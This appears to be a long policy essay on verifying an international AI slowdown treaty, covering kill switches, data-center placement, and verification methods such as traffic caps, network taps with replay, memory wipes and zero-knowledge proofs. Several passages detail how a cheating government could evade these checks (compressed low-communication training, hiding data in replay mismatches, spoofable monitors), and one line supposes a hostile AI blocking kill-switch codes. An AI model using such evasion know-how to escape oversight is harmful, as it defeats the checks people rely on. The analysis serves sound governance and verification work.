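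MIRI considered whether its treaty should end chip production, or even have governments destroy existing chips. Doing so would lengthen the breakout time, which is the time a group would need to build superintelligence once it started trying. A group without chips would first have to develop a chip industry, which is slow and hard to hide. MIRI decided to let production continue because the world benefits from chips and because it thinks inspectors can track them and check how they are used. Countries also have more reason to join if they can keep using their chips under supervision.

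MIRI says only that the benefits of a longer breakout time don't clearly outweigh the downsides. Its answer depends on whether inspectors can check what chips are doing, which MIRI expects to get harder the more capable AI becomes before a treaty takes effect. If MIRI's treaty collapsed, its members would have more chips than when they signed, but fewer new methods than they would have had without the limits on research.

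Davidson would rather ban new data centers and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through software. If the deal then collapsed, anyone who wanted to race would first have to build chips, which takes a long time. He accepts that software is more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects, and that developers might need neuralese sooner. To reduce leakage, he suggests favoring algorithms that only work well on very large numbers of chips, or designing software and hardware together so that the best methods run badly on a covert project's machines.

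He also argues that starting with software keeps more options open. Governments can build more chips later if they need them, but they will be very reluctant to tear down thousands of data centers once they have built them. This is a strong point about hardware, but software progress is hard to reverse too. Once a better algorithm has leaked, governments can't take it back by switching to hardware. Kokotajlo makes roughly this reply, but he told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with Davidson's version.

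### How likely is a collapse?

One Plan A author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7 percent annually and about 19 percent over the first three years. Another author considers a breakdown a bigger danger than covert projects, which he puts at around 20 percent. He expects outcomes to be only about 1.3 times better after a breakdown than after a successful covert project.

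The history of arms control gives some support for pessimism. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, a Chatham House paper (Messmer, 2026), describes how the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated many treaties over the past 20 years. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and New START, which Russia suspended in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine and which expired in 2026. But New START and its predecessor together lasted decades, and the INF Treaty, which placed inspectors at factory gates, lasted more than thirty years. Given this mixed record, a 50 percent chance of collapse within ten years seems a reasonable estimate, though none of those treaties restricted a technology that was changing as fast as AI.

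Plan A and Davidson disagree about how building new data centers would affect these odds. Plan A argues that people will support a deal for longer if it makes them richer and lets AI keep advancing, which is one reason it rejects a full shutdown. Davidson thinks a growing stockpile makes the pause less stable, because a single secret project could win everything within a week.

### Plan A's remedy

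Under a proposal called "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States and China would first agree on a limited reserve of chips, or "cold storage", that each side keeps whatever happens, in roughly the proportions they had before the deal. American companies would then build their new data centers in Mongolia, beside China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, beside the United States. Each country's new chips would also have a kill switch controlled by the rival, and would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from it.

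If the United States began a forbidden training run and refused to stop, China would withhold the codes. If the chips kept running, China could send troops to take the data centers in Mongolia. The Americans there couldn't hold the sites, so they would wreck the chips before leaving to keep China from getting them. The United States would presumably do the same to the Chinese data centers in Canada. Both countries would be left with their reserves, and if they still wanted to race, they would have to do it at about the old speed.

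Kokotajlo recommends using both methods. He says some politicians distrust a technical switch that somebody might hack, and others would never agree to put American data centers in Mongolia. The parties could also add to the reserve over time, as long as the additions didn't make a race more dangerous. For example, they could store models that are safer but need a lot of compute, or chips that can run only such a model because it is permanently built into their circuits.

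Davidson notes in his Forethought essay that destroying data centers would not be enough if the chip factories survived, because the defector could quickly make more chips. Plan A therefore puts the factories, and the robots that could rebuild them, in special economic zones that the rival can also destroy. By the late 2030s, he says, these zones would contain most of the physical economy.

### Near the rival's border or far from it

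A data center's location determines what each side can gain from fighting over it. The table compares an American data center in Mongolia with one in the United States; for Chinese data centers, the countries are reversed.

| Action | In Mongolia | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States defends it | Little chance of success | Good chance of keeping the chips |
| China seizes it | Easy to reach, but the staff can wreck the chips first | Not realistic |
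| China destroys it | Possible without attacking American soil | Requires missile strikes that could start a world war |
| The United States destroys it | Keeps the chips from China and loses little, since they were lost anyway | No reason to do so |

Building the data centers in a remote third country would avoid strikes on American soil, but neither side would clearly control the area. Plan A describes three dangers of distant locations: the two sides could fight a war over the data centers, the owner could successfully defend them, or both sides could decide that destroying the chips is too expensive. If the data centers are near the rival's border, Plan A predicts that the owner would destroy the chips itself, without any bombing.

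That expectation holds only if the owner believes the site is lost. Davidson worries about a defector that has planned in advance to disrupt the rival's forces and fly in its own troops. It wouldn't need to hold the data centers for long if the intelligence explosion took only two weeks and was already under way. It could also copy its model weights and methods to safety before the chips were destroyed. Davidson suggests barring the owner from any military presence in or near the host country.

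Deciding where to put data centers gets harder once a third power catches up. If Europe had some data centers within China's reach and others within America's, neither country could shut down all of Europe's compute by itself. The United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones within China's reach, and China might instead cooperate with Europe against the United States.

### Would either side go through with it?

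Davidson is most concerned that the victim of a violation would choose not to respond. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack could, in this case, stop it from punishing a violator. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to decide whether to destroy American data centers, knowing that it would lose its own and throw its economy into crisis.

The reserve would also put China at a disadvantage. In Plan A's scenario, the United States has 35 percent of world compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent, but the United States has 80 percent of the reserves and China has 8 percent. Destroying everything else would take China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

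Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centers is supposed to require a large sacrifice, so that no government does it over a tariff. A government would make that sacrifice if it expected the other side to conquer the world or lose control of a superintelligence. For lesser disputes, governments would use ordinary diplomatic pressure. He concedes to 80,000 Hours that there is an intermediate case, in which a new American president who favors AI might announce that the technology now looked safe, and other governments, worried but unsure, might let it go ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than the present situation, because everyone would have had several more years to study the risk.

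The reply is fair as a comparison with having no deal, but it partly abandons the claim that the buildup is reversible. The 50 percent estimate includes deals that slowly degrade, and in those cases nothing may ever be frightening enough to make anyone give up most of an economy. The chips would then survive into the race. Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but no person could stop a mistaken strike.

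### False alarms, stolen codes and first strikes

Mistakes would be a serious problem even with people in charge. A critic debating the plan with the AI Futures Project points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disputed judgment by experts who often disagree. The critic also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Kokotajlo answers that he and his coauthors left the rules loose on purpose, would welcome a better proposal, and think even this arrangement improves on the status quo.

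Kill switches could help here if chips started working again when the codes resumed. A government could then pause the other side's data centers while experts examined the evidence, which would do far less harm than destroying them. But a pause that did little harm would also be tempting to use in a trade dispute, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

A country that stole its rival's secret key could forge the messages and keep its chips running after the rival had cut them off. A terrorist group or a hostile AI that blocked the messages could shut down a country's data centers and leave the rival to take the blame. Engineers could make theft harder by dividing the key among several people, and they could make blocking less dangerous by letting chips run for a while after the last message. But this grace period would also help a country that cheats. A grace period of three days, for example, would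 last about a fifth of the two-week explosion that Davidson projects for 2033, and longer than the entire explosion he projects for 2040. Putting the data centers abroad provides a backup if the codes fail, but soldiers would also need time to reach them.

A government might also strike first to gain an advantage. The critic imagines that China, if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, could destroy both countries' data centers and come out ahead. American leaders who foresaw this would refuse to sign. The shares in Davidson's essay suggest that the United States could also have a motive, since its compute lead over China would grow from less than twofold to tenfold. The parties could weaken that motive by dividing the reserve more evenly, but then a breakdown would leave China stronger than before the deal, and Washington would probably object.

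The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin sees an advantage in both sides suffering. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the scheme could let a few powers trigger a "global compute winter". He prefers this to letting them cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves.

### Why would a host country agree?

Canada and Mongolia would host foreign data centers, placed there because a neighboring army could reach them. The entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centers, particularly if they were told that their country was chosen as a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work out. He notes that peace treaties often include concessions that seemed impossible before they were signed.

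Recent events in Canada suggest that the economics may not be enough. In June 2026 Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, stopped a large AI data center near Winnipeg, saying its very limited economic benefits did not outweigh environmental concerns and the region's rural way of life (Epp, 2026, *Premier pulls plug on proposed AI data centre*). Later that month, after Washington had an AI model switched off within three days, Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, described the off switch as an investment risk for provinces betting on data centers. Under Plan A, Washington would hold an off switch for every new Chinese data center in Canada.

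Kokotajlo proposes paying host countries well or finding other ones. He thinks many countries would want to host the data centers because it would give them power. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might otherwise get little out of AI. As a host, it could ask to see what the data centers were doing or to own some of them. It could also threaten to destroy them, since they would be on its territory. He expects difficult negotiations over who else should be able to destroy them.

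It would be easier to find other hosts for the American data centers than for the Chinese ones, because China has fourteen land neighbors and the United States has only Canada and Mexico. If both refused, the Chinese data centers would have to go somewhere farther from American forces, and the deal would depend more on the kill switches.

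## How could a verifier confirm what a new data center is doing?

The other side's inspectors will want to know what a new data center's chips are doing, wherever it is located. The hardest common case is a site that is allowed to run only approved, finished models, such as one of Plan A's inference data centers. The chips there could easily train a new model too, so inspectors have to rule out training without reading the company's model weights or its customers' conversations.

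The checks don't have to be perfect. At the low end of Plan A's estimates, about 0.1 percent of the world's compute is hidden from monitoring. If checks made forbidden training 1,000 times slower at declared sites, all the declared chips in the world would be about as useful to a cheater as the hidden ones, and stricter checks would gain little. If 0.5 percent is hidden, Plan A's median for a Chinese covert project, a 200-fold slowdown would be enough.

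### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think each of their six verification layers could verify compliance on its own if governments built it fully, so a cheater would have to get past every layer in place.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Clearest view of the chip's work | Both sides must trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
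| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Works with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Works with existing chips | Needs a separate trusted cluster to rerun samples |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to use, with precedents | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
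| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | A government can do it alone | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people are weaker at an inference site than at a secret construction project. A few engineers might be able to switch racks to a different kind of work using only software, and a violation that involves fewer people is less likely to leak.

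Power meters alone give only rough evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work could fit within a given power reading. It finds that the limit is loose when the verifier knows only the power and the number format the chips use, because the energy needed for a calculation varies with the job. A verifier can tighten the limit by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy that work should take.

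Four technical methods could give firmer evidence about an inference site. All four depend on guards and inspectors controlling the building, because a hidden cable or a disk carried out in a bag would bypass these methods.

### Limits on data flow between racks

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once on different data. After each step, the copies combine what they have learned by exchanging gradients, which are lists of proposed adjustments, one number for each weight. Copies that only answer users don't need to exchange anything with each other.

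Training a model requires far more network traffic than answering questions with it. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. During training, each copy of the model would have to send about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per step, or more than 100 gigabytes a second with a step every ten seconds. A group of 72 chips answering questions with the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes a second.

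Racks usually connect to two networks. A very fast backend network carries data between racks during training, and a frontend network carries users' prompts and the model's answers. Plan A would remove the backend network from inference sites. The frontend network is also fast enough to carry training gradients, so the verifier would have to cap its speed.

Suppose each rack can send out at most 10 megabytes a second. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, an update is one terabyte and would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to leave the rack. A training run that would normally exchange updates every ten seconds would be about 10,000 times slower.

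A cheater could respond by compressing updates and exchanging them less often. Covenant-72B was trained with updates compressed 146-fold and exchanged only once every 30 steps. If that worked for a model with a trillion weights, each exchange would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes under the cap, after five minutes of computation. Training would be only about ten times slower. Nobody has shown that the technique works at that size. Covenant-72B's training used 20 copies of the model, and a large data center would need thousands.

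Sarbakysh and Moskvin, working under a MIRI supervisor, tested the basic idea on real hardware. They used an ordinary network cable to connect two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. A monitoring program on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds.

| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Training a language model in the usual way | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Training with rare exchanges (every 500 steps) | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
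| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Answering text prompts | About 10 kilobytes a second |

The traffic limit was 1 megabyte a second. All the permitted jobs stayed below it once the model had loaded, and both kinds of training set off the alarm. DiLoCo, the training method that exchanges data less often, cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still easy to detect.

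An alarm is different from a cap, though. Their figures imply that the ordinary run lasted about an hour and a half. Under a hard cap of 1 megabyte a second, sending DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours, which is roughly 20 times as long. That is far less than a thousandfold slowdown, and it is for a small model with 8 billion weights.

The experiment shows that the traffic patterns differ, but the monitor would not stop a government from cheating. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring program runs on the prover's own machines. A real system would need a separate device that the verifier can inspect. Loading a model also breaks the limit, so the parties would have to agree on an exception, for instance by sending approved weights through a server that checks them first.

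*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief by the company Lucid Computing, proposes limiting memory as well as traffic to make the slowdown much larger. A data center would be divided into "pods", each just big enough to run one approved model, and every user's request would go to a random pod. Two pods could then not easily cooperate on one training run. In the brief's example, a cheater wants to train a model ten times larger than today's biggest. Each copy would need the memory of 36 to 71 pods during training, so it would have to be spread across pods with slow connections between them.

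Lucid Computing estimates that this would make training at least 350 times slower, even with a fairly generous cap of 125 megabytes a second for each 72-chip pod. The estimate comes from an analysis by an AI system, and nobody has built the design yet. The design also offers weaker protection against training a model no larger than today's, which fits more easily into the pods. That would be a serious gap under a rule like MIRI's, which bans even fairly small new training runs.

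Traffic limits reveal almost nothing except how much data a company moves. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple versions in a couple of person-weeks. Lucid Computing's version would be more disruptive because its pods could only answer requests. A separate system outside the pod would have to run a model's web searches and code.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* raises a more basic objection, that traffic limits might hardly slow reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from them. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference and require little communication. An inference site could therefore do much of the work for a training run completed elsewhere. The model making the attempts would need new weights from time to time, so a verifier could also cap incoming data. But a site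 that handles a lot of video needs a high cap, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning.

### Network taps and replay

A traffic limit can't show which model a site is running. To find out, the verifier has to compare what went into the chips with what came out. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, Cankaya describes how to do this with existing chips:

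1. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, for example by splitting the light in an optical fiber.
2. A device computes a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short string that acts as a fingerprint, because any change to the data changes it.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover stores the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must enter the matching prompts and answers into an isolated replay cluster.
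5. The cluster runs the approved model on the same prompts and reports whether it gets the same answers.

The prover can't later replace an incriminating record with an innocent one, because the replacement would have a different hash. If everything leaving the site passes through the taps, a cheater would have to disguise the results of a secret training run as ordinary answers, and those answers would fail a replay.

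The verifier can learn a lot from a small sample. If it replays one computation in 1,000, each forbidden computation has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping notice. The chance that all of them escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, if there are 1,000, about 5 percent if there are 3,000, and about 1 in 22,000 if there are 10,000. The number of permitted computations doesn't affect these odds.

Replaying one computation in 1,000 takes about 0.1 percent of the site's compute, or 1 percent if the replay cluster is a tenth as efficient. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

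#### Can a replay match exactly?

The sampling calculation assumes that rerunning a truthfully reported computation gives the same result. AI chips seem to violate this assumption, since the same model often gives slightly different numbers for the same prompt. A computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together).

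*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are predictable. With the same type of chip, software and batch size, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different physical cards. The only random results came from a few software routines for compressed models, which added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of the conditions are fixed in advance, so the operator would mainly need to record the batch size, which is one extra number for each pass through the model.

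Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It correctly predicted the results of a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small language model. A verifier might therefore be able to check a chip's work without owning that kind of chip. The method would also have to work on the software that the biggest companies use for their own models, and outsiders can't test whether it does.

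If the replay allows small mismatches, a cheater can hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the room for hidden information at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). A site with 200,000 chips working at full speed could then leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

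*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests measuring the difference between a data center's outputs and the replayed ones when replay can't reproduce them exactly. The better an approved computation predicts each output, the less room the output has for a hidden message, so the verifier can put an upper limit on how much information could have leaked.

#### Recording all of a site's traffic

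In a paper published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a design for recording everything that enters or leaves a data center. A gateway at the edge of the site would hash the contents of every message. It would also overwrite unused parts of the message format and release messages on a fixed schedule, so that nobody could signal through formatting or timing.

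Neither country would have to trust the other's processors. Fiber splitters would let each side watch the gateway without being able to interfere with it, and the two sides would jointly generate the random numbers it uses. The prover could confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. Hashes of very short messages could still reveal their contents, because a verifier could hash every likely phrase and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip could guess phrases of up to about seven tokens within a month, and they recommend hashing longer stretches together.

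The storage is affordable. For a site with 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second, the prover would keep at most 1,260 petabytes of records a year. The disks would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. The verifier's hashes would take up another 200 petabytes. Both storage estimates assume a very wasteful format, with a separate message for every token.

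No one has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but the example site would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of the hashing step on real hardware. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but it fell behind with the smallest packets, which are 64 bytes. A programmable network card, which would take up much less space than a server, reached only about 162 gigabits a second.

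These results suggest that hashing is practical at the edge of a site, where there are relatively few cables. Overwriting and rescheduling the messages at that speed would take additional work. Tapping the backend network would be harder because it has many more cables, some of them faster. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists as unresolved whether a split signal would be strong enough there and whether factories could make enough taps. An inference site with no backend network would avoid both problems, which is a good reason to design new sites that way.

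A network tap at the edge of the site can stop training results from getting out, but it can't prove that nobody is training inside. Cankaya and colleagues recommend also checking how the chips' time is used, to confirm that declared work accounts for their full capacity.

#### Who owns the replay cluster?

Replay exposes much more information than a traffic limit does, because the cluster that does the replay needs the model weights, the code that runs them and real users' conversations. Whoever builds that cluster might be able to make it leak this information.

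If the verifier builds the computer that replays the data center's work, it can be sure that the computer runs the program the prover claims, but the prover has to worry about its secrets. If the prover builds the computer, the secrets are safer, but the verifier can't read the program and may not be able to tell whether it is an approved model or a piece of a training run. A match between the replay and the data center's records would not rule out training, because a perfect replay of a training run would also match.

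Reuter and colleagues propose a possible solution in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. They define a property called compartmentalization, which inference has but training a large new model lacks. Roughly, a site's work is compartmentalized if it consists of many separate pieces, each needing only a small input and a small amount of computing on top of a fixed model. The verifier can check the size of the inputs and the amount of computing without seeing the contents.

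The figures in this paragraph come from one of the paper's authors. Anyone with the fixed model and its code can reproduce an answer from about 2 megabytes of input per million tokens. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens takes about a million times as much input and computing. A cheater could divide the training into small steps, but each step would need the previous step's final state as input. For a very large model, that state is 10 to 20 terabytes, which is millions of times over the limit.

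This fixes a weakness in the sampling calculation, which counts computations without accounting for their size. If each computation has to be small, a cheater gains little from a thousand undetected ones. Reuter and colleagues argue that their protocols would catch even training methods designed to evade them. The argument is promising but theoretical, and outside experts need to try to break it. The claim covers only large training runs, so small modifications to an existing model might still go undetected.

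#### Mistakes and accusations

In a working paper, Cankaya expects a verifier to screen millions of computations a day. If one honest computation in a million failed its replay because of a hardware fault, the verifier would get several false alarms every day. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but if governments ignored them, cheaters could blame their violations on hardware faults. The two sides would need to measure the normal error rate before the deal takes effect and agree on how to investigate failures above that rate.

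### Memory wipes

A rack whose memory is never erased could slowly accumulate the results of forbidden training. A verifier could prevent this by having the prover erase each rack regularly and reload only approved models.

The verifier checks that the memory is empty by making the prover fill it with numbers that nobody could have prepared in advance, and then asking for the numbers at randomly chosen locations. The prover has to answer faster than it could recompute them. If it answers correctly, the numbers must be taking up the memory, which leaves no space for anything else.

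Amodo Design built a working version on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a playing card, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then took measurements on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled them up to a tray from a newer system, the GB200. According to Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, wiping everything on the tray could take over 24 hours, while wiping everything except the disks would take about 43 minutes.

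The disks are slow because they can't sustain their advertised speeds. Amodo's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged around 160 megabytes a second. At that speed, filling the tray's 15 terabytes of storage takes about a day. The working memory was also slow at first. Generating the numbers for 130 gigabytes in one piece would have taken about 61 hours, because the method has to compute roughly 2,000 numbers for every one it keeps. Splitting the memory into small chunks cut this to minutes.

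It isn't clear how much memory a wipe would leave untouched. Amodo Design expects the memory that can't be wiped, such as the space for the basic operating software, to total less than 1 gigabyte. One outside reader tentatively concluded from the test that more than 100 terabytes per rack would remain, but that figure doesn't appear in Amodo's account and may refer to disks that the faster wipe leaves out.

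A daily 43-minute wipe would take about 3 percent of a rack's working time, and a weekly 24-hour wipe would take 14 percent. New data centers could avoid the 24-hour wipe by keeping all disks outside the racks. Amodo is also looking at writing to several disks in parallel. Network switches have memory too, and someone still has to work out how to wipe it.

The method exposes no secrets, because the verifier gets back only the numbers it sent. It also doesn't show what the rack did before the wipe. Its main use is to strengthen the traffic limit. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a rack can take in at most 864 gigabytes a day. If the prover wipes the rack daily, the rack can never receive a full one-terabyte update between wipes. The two methods would particularly slow low-communication training, which depends on each rack building up large changes between exchanges.

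The combination needs a separate route for reloading approved models, since a one-terabyte model would also take 28 hours to arrive under the cap. Racks that can reach each other must all be wiped at the same time, or the prover could move data from one to another and back.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement might be that an answer came from an approved model and a recorded prompt. The prover would publish a hash of the approved model in advance and later prove statements about the model without showing anyone the weights. The two sides would not need a replay cluster that they both trust.

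Zero-knowledge proofs would be ideal if they took less computation to produce. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reviews the existing systems, the fastest of which takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving training requires about 500,000 times the original computation. In an informal experiment on very small models, proving that a model had produced one token took over a million times as long as producing it.

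Sampling helps here too. If a site spends 0.1 percent of its compute on proofs and each proof takes a million times as much compute as the token it covers, it can prove one token in a billion. A cheater could expect to get away with about a billion false tokens, or around 2 gigabytes of hidden data. That is a tiny fraction of the size of a large model, so a million-fold overhead seemed tolerable.

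Specialists later pointed out that this estimate was too low. A model reads all the preceding text before it produces a token, so the proof has to cover that text too. If the text averages 10,000 tokens, the proof takes about another 10,000 times as much computation. The same budget would then cover one token in 10 trillion, and a cheater could expect to hide about 20 terabytes, enough for several large models. Better methods are reportedly in development, but for now the added computation makes the approach impractical for inference sites.

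Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper way to check that a declared training run followed an approved plan. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results as it trained. An auditor would later choose a few steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that small samples of the arithmetic were correct. The researchers estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mostly because the developer would have to use slower software that always gives the same result.

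This estimate doesn't include producing the proofs, and the system doesn't exist yet. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models built from many specialized parts, as many leading models are. It would be more useful at Plan A's research data centers than at sites that are not supposed to train anything.

Zero-knowledge proofs expose the fewest secrets of any method that checks the computation itself, though current systems usually reveal the model's architecture. They are only as reliable as the software that defines them, and bugs in such software have allowed provers to prove false statements. Taps are still needed, because a proof about recorded prompts can't rule out unrecorded ones.

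### Added devices or built-in features?

Traffic limits, taps and wipes can all work with existing chips. A deal could also require new features in chips made after it is signed.

Some of these features are already common. Many AI chips have a protected mode, called confidential computing, in which the chip keeps its work encrypted and signs a statement about the software it is running. With the right software, this could show which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this use as near-term because several cloud companies already have the underlying technology. But the main services that sell access to models, including Google's and Amazon's, don't yet offer it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents such a feature.

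The signature proves only that somebody with the chip's secret key signed the statement. China would have to trust that an American manufacturer had not given the key to an American data center, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique could assure one country that a rival had not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture.

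Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are meant to let a verifier confirm what a data center's chips are doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. The processor's design would be public so that both sides could examine it. A sealed enclosure around both chips would show signs of tampering, or permanently disable the AI chip if someone tried to break in. The two governments could change the rules later only if both approved.

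In the strongest version, all data going in and out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. The processor could then count the chip's operations or block data for a forbidden job, and the verifier would not have to trust the AI chip. Taps and replay, by contrast, can only detect a violation after it happens. The ability to block data is also a risk, because a flaw in the processor could let one country shut down another's data centers.

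Designers could go further and make the single-model chips suggested for the reserves. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes them as possible in theory but too restrictive for companies that update their models often.

Devices added to existing chips are closer to ready. Traffic limits could come first, followed by taps and perhaps memory wipes. A secure replay cluster would take more work. FlexHEG is "still in an early design stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into the chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace older hardware. A version that attaches to existing chips would be quicker, but easier for a cheater to disconnect.

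The added devices are close to ready, but they may not be secure against a government. The MIRI test used four chips and one simple evasion method, and most of the other designs have had no adversarial testing. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a review in which Amodo rates such testing among the least developed parts of the field.

Built-in features would be worth adding even late if the number of chips grew rapidly. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, chips without the features would make up only 16 percent of the total two years after all new chips began to include them. A deal could begin with added devices and write the built-in features into the specifications for later chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference are becoming harder to tell apart, so the rules may also need to change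 by then.

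## How could AI research itself be monitored?

Even if a verifier knew what every chip was doing, AI could keep advancing, because better methods get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

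### What better methods do to a fixed limit

MIRI's draft treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that needs that many operations when the treaty is signed will need only 10²² a little over four years later. Anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt anyone could monitor those. They therefore want to restrict the research itself, though they dislike the idea.

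Figures from Anthropic suggest that fixed limits on training compute are already becoming less effective. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

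California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. With a threefold improvement each year, this tenfold cut would offset about two years of improvement.

The covert project in Plan A's scenario has 500,000 H100-equivalents. At half their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in under five days, so the final training run would not be an obstacle. Finding out which methods work would be harder. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. But under Plan A, other companies would run many of those experiments and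 publish the results.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, concludes that unmonitored compute may already be close to dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The correction is fair, but a few more years of similar savings in compute would eliminate the margin.

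OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that don't depend on counting operations. Developers would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run and before any post-training. Kaplan objects that this misses everything a model gains in post-training. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that combines many tests:

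| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

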